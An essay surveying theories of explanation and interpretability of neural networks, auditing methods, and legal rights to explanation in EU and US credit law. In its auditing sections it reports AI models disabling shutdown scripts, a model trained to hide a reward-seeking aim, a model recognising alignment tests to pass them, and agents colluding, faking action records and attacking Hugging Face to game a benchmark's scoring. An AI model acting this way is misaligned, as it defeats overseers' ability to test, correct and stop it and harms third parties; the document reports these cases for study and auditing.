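Erasmus and colleagues think that philosophers of science had already worked out much of what an explanation is. An explanation consists of something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. Hempel's deductive model, his later model for statistical laws, Salmon's causal theory and the new mechanists' theory each describe a different process. Erasmus and colleagues argue that all four apply to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon.

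They illustrate this with an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories by the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. In a hospital, it agreed with experts 90% of the time. A deductive explanation of one result lists the network's weights and connections and the numbers that encode the image, adds the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and derives the result. A statistical explanation of the network's accuracy cites its training procedure and data. A causal explanation follows the signals through the layers, and a mechanistic one describes the parts and what each does.

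Erasmus and colleagues conclude that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. If a law explains an event, so do ten more detailed laws that together imply that law, because the event still follows from them. But greater complexity makes networks harder to understand. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as using one explanation to produce a more understandable one. The bank's engineer might start with the full calculation of 0.23 and end with the sentence "the postcode raised the score".

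The definition from Erasmus and colleagues is the strongest case for a single concept, since it covers both circuits and letters to applicants. But if someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a witch had hexed it, they still count the result as an explanation, only a worse one. Their definition also seems to exclude the Gemini probes, which most people would consider interpretability research, because a probe that detects a harmful request doesn't turn one explanation into a clearer one.

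The definition also does not specify who must find the new explanation more understandable. An engineer can follow a report that names an internal component more easily than a page of weights, but the applicant may not be able to follow either. In that case, the report is an interpretation only for the engineer. Erasmus and colleagues note that most recent accounts of understanding require some relation between an explanation and its audience.

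They nevertheless reject pragmatic theories of explanation. They argue that people can pick whichever traditional account suits their aims without making those aims part of what an explanation is. They add that pragmatists accept the same three-part structure and merely complicate it. Their main reason is that keeping explanation separate from understanding shows where complexity causes problems. This keeps the audience out of their definition of explanation. But they define interpretability by what is more understandable, so even these opponents of pragmatism have a concept of interpretability that depends on an audience.

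### Páez on what explainable AI is looking for

Páez had already argued that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, and that people should seek understanding by other means, such as simpler models that show how a network behaves. He also denies that the four traditional accounts of explanation apply to deep networks as they do to natural phenomena. He thinks that what explainable AI researchers call explanation bears little resemblance to scientific explanation, so he prefers the label "understandable AI". He would judge people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it.

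He has a good case against Hempel's deductive model. A law of nature has to hold generally and not by coincidence, whereas the bank's weights describe one network until somebody retrains it. Erasmus and colleagues stretch the term when they call such premises "law-like". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, would like the field to find real laws, but they rate three common methods (grouping similar activations, sparse autoencoders and circuits) as poor in this respect. His objection is weaker against mechanistic explanation. Networks have parts that interact in known ways, and Erasmus and colleagues say that artificial neurons are in some respects simpler than biological ones, which mechanists already explain.

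Judging understanding by successful use doesn't make interpretability one concept either. A loan officer may have learned from past mistakes when to overrule the network, without knowing how it computes a score. An engineer may be able to repair the network but be bad at spotting the applications it gets wrong. By Páez's standard, each understands the network for one use but not the other. Erasmus and colleagues would deny that the officer understands why the network gives the scores it does, however well she uses it, because they think understanding something requires an explanation of it.

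### A definition that leaves the audience out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define only mechanistic interpretability, and they do so by what its explanations are like. An explanation qualifies if it is:

- Model-level, which means that it explains the network itself and not the product built around it. A chatbot, for example, also has a procedure for picking words and may use other software.
- Ontic, which means that the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
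- Causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- Falsifiable, which means that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

None of these conditions involves a listener. They exclude, for example, explaining a chatbot by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, because that reasoning belongs to the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such work may well be useful and only want a different name for it.

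Their requirement that an explanation have no gaps is hard to meet. The engineer's patching result shows that one component carried much of the postcode's effect, but not how that component detects the postcode or how later layers use its signal. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that a similar requirement, for a complete causal path from input to output, excludes most early work in the field. One of the field's best-known findings is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". To meet the requirement, a researcher would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how that leads it to predict "B".

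The first condition has little to do with the nature of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field settled on networks rather than whole systems by historical accident.

The second requires some way to tell whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the effects of interventions on them, probably matches what the network does. Sutter and colleagues' perfect fits on networks with random weights weaken this argument, because a flexible enough map can produce this kind of success by itself.

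### Do the explanatory virtues let the audience back in?

Even explanations that seem to meet all four conditions can conflict. Two teams that studied the same algorithmic task produced apparently valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define several of them mathematically. E is the explanation, x_T the data it was fitted to, x_I data that arrive later, and B the background theory:

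accuracy = P(x_T | E)

fruitfulness = P(x_I | E)

prior = P(E | B)

description length = |E|_B, in bits (the shorter, the more concise)

Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) minus complexity. This addresses the problem with flexible maps, since it penalises a good fit that depends on extra freedom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard. A feature may help to reconstruct a network's activations but have little effect on the network's performance, so researchers can adjust the feature almost at will.

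The formulas have no term for an audience, but B has to be somebody's background theory, much like van Fraassen's K. Suppose two explanations fit the bank's past decisions equally well. One is that the network penalises the postcodes on a certain published list, and the other is a rule about debts that takes 100 bits to write down. An auditor who knows 16 such lists needs 4 bits to pick out the right one. An engineer who has never seen the lists needs a yes or no for each of 1,000 postcodes, which takes 1,000 bits. The postcode explanation is therefore more concise than the debt rule for the auditor but less concise for the engineer.

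This is awkward for a property that is supposed to indicate truth, because the two of them are studying the same network. Knowing a list is hardly evidence that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could avoid the problem by letting B stand for what the whole research field accepts, but the property would then still depend on an audience, namely the field.

The audience matters more explicitly in what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call pragmatic utility, which is an explanation's usefulness for some task, such as making a model forget something. They count this as a kind of fruitfulness, although their formula for fruitfulness only measures how well an explanation predicts new data. The applicant may have no use for an explanation that predicts well and may benefit from a false one. Usefulness is sometimes evidence of truth, as when an engineer removes the component identified in an explanation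 and the model forgets exactly what the explanation predicted. But it isn't reliable evidence for every audience, and they require virtues to be reliable indicators of truth.

In their paper on the definition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor it. So on their view, the audience considerably affects which explanation is best, but not whether an explanation counts as mechanistic.

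### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Few researchers use the word as strictly as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
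| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the dominant method for image classifiers at the time. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Another community had published research on the internals of these models since 2016 and had run its own workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they were worried about the risks of AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs and forums. Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools, but many of these researchers later adopted the label too, since it attracted students and funding.

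The technical boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability research became hard to draw. In a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with introducing it, which used the technique to edit a model. Researchers in the mechanistic community also returned to gradient-based attribution, although Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to move away from such methods.

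Readers can expect evidence about causes when the term has its narrow technical meaning, but its cultural meanings mostly indicate something about the authors. Loose usage is harmless when writers declare it, as Williams and colleagues do in a footnote explaining that they include earlier work on language and vision. Otherwise, a reader may see the label on a paper that only describes activations and assume that its authors have tested what those activations do.

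### When the ambiguity does harm

"Interpretability" can safely cover many questions as long as researchers say which one they are answering. Specifying Räz's two columns and a contrast class would usually be enough. The ambiguity is harmful when researchers achieve one aim and report that they have achieved another.

The early history of probes is an example. Researchers trained these classifiers on a language network's activations to find out what the network had learned about grammar and other features of language. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these experiments lacked proper baselines. Studies in 2018 and 2019 showed that, without careful design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

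A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover, say, a word's part of speech from the activations. Some researchers took this as evidence of what the network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as a problem of experimental design, but the researchers had also moved from a question about the activations to one about training. In Räz's scheme, the training procedure would then have to appear in the last column, and an experiment on the trained network alone, without a null baseline, can't justify putting it there.

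Later researchers limited probes to simple mappings or accounted for how complex a probe had to be. Others intervened on what the probes had found to test whether the network used it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the linear probes and sparse autoencoders now popular in mechanistic interpretability are open to many of the same criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence. They also note that popular introductions to the field often start their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relies on one could easily miss the warnings about probes, which are several years older.

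## What do engineers and auditors ask of a network's internals?

An engineer who looks inside a network usually wants to change something, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the developer's claims about the network are true. They may run the same experiment on the same component, but the engineer can stop once she has a change that works, while the auditor may have to rule out everything that would make the developer's claim false. This difference affects how much of a network each needs to understand, a question interpretability researchers have been arguing about since late 2025.

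### Judging research by what it lets people do

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Their final goal is for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to turn out well. Because researchers can't yet experiment on such systems, the team picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that it can measure on today's models to track progress. For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in future systems, a proxy task is to give a model a goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told about it can find it.

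The team adopted this approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations from a few features at a time. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team learned more by using them for specific tasks. It had expected probes built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't, as Kantamneni and colleagues also found. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had looked for, such as internal signals for whether a model has learned any facts about a given person or place.

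Nanda and his colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. To find out why, the team read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. This suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the team rewrote the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

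An engineer could use this answer without looking at an activation. It may not hold for other models, though. Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the new prompt.

### The case for complete circuits

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each run gives the programmer a little information, which may add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding of a network to help in the same way when different hypotheses, for instance about whether a model is scheming against its developers, predict the same behaviour. Understanding also matters because future models will differ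 from current ones, and someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao thinks that ambitious research has good measures of its own. In one, researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another tests whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores to mean that the measures leave plenty of room for progress, but they also show that full understanding is far off.

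As evidence of progress, Gao cites the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing "Mary" over "John", which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also tests its circuits somewhat more strictly, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text instead of over sentences for one task. But it found these circuits in new models it had built to be easier to interpret, while the bank's engineer has to work with the network she already has. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

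A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for strong but fallible arguments instead, the commenter sees little reason not to call their work pragmatic. Nanda's team would welcome a highly complex method if it did better on an important task. The remaining dispute is mainly about where researchers should put their effort next, and whether a more faithful circuit counts as progress before anyone has used it.

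Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask for a use in advance. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team allows some exploration out of curiosity, but suggests that after about two weeks researchers look for a task that would confirm their findings.

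### Two senses of "pragmatic"

The word "pragmatic" can lead readers to confuse the view of Nanda and his colleagues with van Fraassen's theory of explanation. Joshi and colleagues write that the pragmatic attitude to interpretability "is not new" and cite a 1980 work by "Bas", apparently meaning Bas van Fraassen. Both views refer to people's purposes, but van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a question that a context has fixed, while Nanda and his colleagues make a claim about research methods, that people fool themselves less if they test their work on tasks.

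Someone can accept either claim without the other. A follower of Salmon could still use proxy tasks to decide which causes to look for, and a follower of van Fraassen could study why-questions of no practical use. The DeepMind team's programme covers research that either uses a model's internals or aims at understanding, so it also includes work that doesn't try to explain anything. For example, a method that changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations qualifies even if nobody knows why it works.

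### When the number moves

This breadth worries the blogger yogesh, who argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that interpretability has two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen number. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. When researchers try to keep both, yogesh expects the second to take over, because improvements in a number are easier to recognise. Work on internals is then at a disadvantage, because it takes more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box but has to beat them on the same number, and it gets no credit for insight into the model.

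Google DeepMind's researchers anticipated part of this objection. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but miss real deception. They also reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks she understands a behaviour can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. Some of the same researchers had claimed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse, and this prediction could have failed.

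The reply works for predictions that would be hard to get right without the explanation. Even then, success supports only a narrow claim. Joshi and colleagues conclude that such an experiment shows only that intervening on the direction changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the direction is the mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

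The complaint about cost matters more to scientists than to the bank's engineer. If retraining the network without postcodes works better than editing a component, she has no reason to prefer the edit.

### Who can act on a finding?

Orgad and colleagues put the idea of usefulness into a definition. Research on interpretability is actionable if its insights lead people to take actions, for purposes outside interpretability, that they would not have taken otherwise. The last condition resembles Harding and colleagues' measure of a good explanation, which gives no credit for telling a listener to do what she was going to do anyway. Orgad and colleagues grade work by how precisely it specifies an action and by how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. They then match actions to audiences:

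| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Choose training data, remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts in a field, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in terms of that field |
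| End users | Trust an output or override it | Reasons in everyday terms |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Most of the successes they list belong to the first two rows. In 2017, Koh and Liang estimated the influence of individual training examples and used the results to find mislabelled data and improve accuracy. In 2025, Agia and others did something similar for robots and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. The discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of network. Potts gives more examples in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including a discovery about image models that led to better ones.

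None of these successes required understanding a whole network. Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes make up a small fraction of the literature. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training were often better than interpretability methods at changing a language model's behaviour. They therefore want researchers to compare their methods with these ordinary alternatives, and to check that an intervention does not change unrelated behaviour.

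The last row of the table doesn't quite fit auditors. An auditor might write a summary of the whole system at the end of her work. To check a developer's claim, she first needs evidence that could contradict it, and a summary supplied by the developer is unlikely to provide that.

### Finding an aim that somebody has hidden

Auditors can practise on a model whose hidden aim is known to the people who trained it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rewarded by the programs that score models during training, even where those programs were mistaken, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about the aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

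The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so this result doesn't establish that auditors need access to internals. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing itself. Google DeepMind's researchers admire the study but note that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search. Measuring what the internals add would also require a team with the weights but no data and another with the data but no weights. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

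The weights-only condition may matter more to an auditor of a real model, because the developer can withhold the training data, and the data may contain no document that reveals the problem.

### A model that recognised the test

Developers publish the results of such checks in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them, so an auditor who took the result as evidence of safety could have been misled.

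A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey looked for a way to make the model behave as if nobody were testing it. The team used a steering vector, a list of numbers that one adds to or subtracts from a network's activations to strengthen or weaken a tendency. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test, and record the model's activations on each.
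2. Subtract one set of activations from the other, to get a direction that stands for recognising a test.
3. Run the alignment tests again while subtracting this direction from the model's activations.

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Testing outputs alone had given the wrong answer because the model's behaviour depended on whether it represented itself as being watched. More realistic tests might have helped, but they are hard to write for a model that can recognise text produced by other models.

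The 8% needs to be interpreted as carefully as the 0%, because the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then have produced bad behaviour that the model would never show on its own. Nanda and his colleagues doubt that this happened, but they think auditors should check for it. One check is to subtract other directions of the same size that have nothing to do with tests. If the rate rises just as much, recognition of the test does not explain the increase.

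Auditors also need to choose the direction carefully. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, one of the bad behaviours at issue. If an auditor tried many directions and kept the one that revealed the most misbehaviour, the high rate would be partly due to her selection. Lindsey's team therefore thinks auditors should choose a direction by how well it suppresses recognition of the test, not by how much misbehaviour results. Anthropic has since published another tool, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into ordinary text.

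### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could break into software. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

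This is an answer to a contrastive question, why the agents sought information about the scoring rather than the answers. It rests on several pieces of evidence:

- The agents could already produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they had a cheat for every task within four hours, days before the attack.
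- They believed that the scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. They had got this idea from the paper that describes the benchmark.
- Between 9 July and the start of the attack, most of their activity went into ways to get round this supposed check.
- In their messages and written reasoning, they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scoring worked. Many were already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

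The agents' belief about the scoring was false. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Their attack is therefore explained by how they thought the scoring worked rather than how it really worked.

All of this evidence is text that the agents wrote. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test whether it would still have attacked if told how the scoring really worked. By the standard Joshi and colleagues apply to research on internals, the evidence shows an association between what the agents wrote and what they did.

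Written reasoning can also misrepresent what drives a model, but there is some reason to trust it in this case. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked commands, though all the fakes METR found were small tests. However, the agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scoring program wouldn't read it, so they had little motive to disguise their aims in it. This doesn't prove that the stated aims caused the attack.

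Another weakness is that the investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR warns that these agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and that it may not have noticed if they lied.

The explanation of an attack depends on the contrast in the question. The agents looked for ways to cheat rather than solving their tasks because many tasks were impossible, roughly 30% to 40% according to ExploitGym's creators. According to METR, agents joined the same attack rather than staying out because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

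The scope that METR agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it, so the findings don't show an engineer what to change. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

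The scope also shows how an audited company can influence an audit without anyone stating anything false. OpenAI set the dates and asked METR to also examine whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable and the answer is informative, but a reader who saw only that answer might blame the attack on badly designed tasks and never ask about the inclination to join in.

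### How the two audiences' questions differ

Suppose the bank's developer claims to have repaired the network so that it no longer uses postcodes. The engineer and the auditor might then ask:

| | Engineer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | This applicant still scores 0.23 | Applicants from some postcodes still score higher |
| Contrast class | The 0.18 she would score after a successful repair | The equal scores that the claim would lead one to expect |
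| Relevance relation | A cause that the engineer can change without spoiling other decisions | Any route from postcode to score, whether or not anyone can change it |

The auditor could also ask about the single score of 0.23, with the same contrast, and the last row would still differ. If the postcode acts through a component that the bank bought from another company and can't alter, the auditor has her answer but the engineer has to keep looking. Salmon could accept this too, because the component is a cause of the score whether or not it is useful to the engineer.

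The two audiences also need different amounts of evidence. Networks often compensate when somebody switches a part off, and Nanda's team counts this among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Suppose that one component adds 0.05 to the applicant's score because of her postcode, and that a second component, normally idle, adds 0.04 if the first stops working. Switching off the first lowers her score only from 0.23 to 0.22. The engineer sees that the repair has failed, finds the second component and switches that off too. The score falls to 0.18, and the engineer may reasonably stop there. The auditor still has to check whether a third component does the same for other applicants.

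An auditor checking whether a model uses postcodes can learn a lot without looking inside it, because she knows which input to change. She can change the postcode on many applications and see whether the score moves. If she is looking for a concealed aim, she doesn't know which inputs would reveal it, and a model that recognises tests may not act on the aim during them. Evidence from internals is most valuable to her in this case, but it is also hardest to make complete, because she would have to show that the aim isn't anywhere in the network. The commenter on Gao's post thinks nobody can give this kind of answer with certainty. Orgad and colleagues likewise say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public. An auditor can still report which routes she tested and what her tests would have missed.

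## Can findings about a network's internals answer the questions that law and regulators ask?

An auditor can choose what to ask about a network, but someone relying on a legal right can only ask what the law entitles her to ask. Laws on AI provide for two different kinds of question. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her, which calls for an explanation of the decision. A supervisor may want to know why anyone should believe that a model is safe enough to use, and needs evidence for that claim. Hempel distinguished these two uses of "why" because a good reason to believe something need not explain it.

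### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand human intervention. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

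The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the poor rating.

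A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

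The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, but an organisation cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them, though press releases are not binding. The judgment suggests that one way to meet the standard is to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

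That suggestion would not answer all of CK's questions. She also wanted to know why the rating that mattered differed from the score she received, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any such difference. Her question contrasts two results for the same person. If the firm used the same data for both, no change to her data would explain the difference, so the firm would have to say how the two calculations differed.

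Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court had dealt with this difficulty in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

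The AI Act's Article 86 also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Article 86 applies only where European law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant who was refused credit fully automatically would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more if a loan officer refused her after reading the network's score.

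The start date of this right is unclear. The Act gives 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. For the group that includes credit scoring, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not among the postponed provisions, so it is formally in force, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply. The amended Act also excludes high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A literal reading would prevent the applicant from using Article 86 against a network that the bank had installed before that date and left unchanged.

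### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't say only that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why they counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

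The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders still have these duties when they use a model too complex to explain. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or it may compare her with all applicants. These are different contrast classes, and they can produce different reasons. Suppose the bank's score were

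score = 0.004 × debts + 0.03 × missed payments + 0.05 × flagged postcode

Debts are in thousands of euros. The last term is 0.05 if the postcode is on a list of areas with many past defaults and 0 otherwise. The applicant has debts of 30, two missed payments and a postcode on the list, so she scores 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.23. The averages below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who narrowly passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
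|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.120 | 0.128 | −0.008 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Missed payments | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Postcode | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The main reason for the applicant's refusal was her missed payments if she is compared with people who narrowly passed, but her debts if she is compared with all applicants. In the first comparison, her debts counted slightly in her favour. The lender may use either method, and she will probably not know which one produced the reasons in her letter.

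None of these laws uses van Fraassen's terms, but one can read a why-question into each:

| | Topic | Contrast class | Relevance relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | This automated result | The result that different data would have given, or another result for the same person | The data and principles actually used, stated so that she can contest the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | Not stated | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
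| Regulation B | The lender's refusal | Acceptance, with other applicants as the comparison | The principal factors among those the lender considered |

A circuit diagram would be a poor answer to any of these legal questions. Under the GDPR, it is the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected. Under Regulation B, the name of an internal component isn't a reason the applicant could recognise. Under Article 86, the system's role includes how the loan officer used the score, which happened outside the network.

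A bank may still need the engineer's findings to support the explanation it gives an applicant. The GDPR requires an account of the principles "actually applied", so a bank that attributes a refusal to missed payments should be able to show that its network used that information. Legally, an explanation's faithfulness matters as much as its simplicity, although the applicant can usually judge only its simplicity.

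### What a counterfactual explanation can do

The Court's suggestion about varying a person's data resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They suggested telling people what change to their data would have led to the result they wanted. They thought this could help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to do differently, without anyone having to describe the model's internals. To find the change, a program searches for altered data x′ that minimise

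λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data x′, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The larger λ is, the closer f(x′) must be to y′.

The bank accepts anyone who scores 0.20 or less, so with the formula above it could truthfully tell the applicant any of the following:

- With debts of €22,500 instead of €30,000, you would have got the loan.
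- With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the loan.
- With a postcode that is not flagged, you would have got the loan.

Each statement is short, and anyone who can run the network can check it. But Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) show in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* that such a statement can omit grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €100,000. This may be true even if the bank would have lent to a man with her actual income. She then learns what to change, but not her best ground for contesting the refusal.

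Asher and his co-authors hold that a good explanation must resolve whatever puzzled the person who asked. The bank's answer could do that if she had thought her salary was high enough. They therefore add a fairness requirement: an explanation must also reveal biases that might harm her, including discrimination she may never have suspected or asked about.

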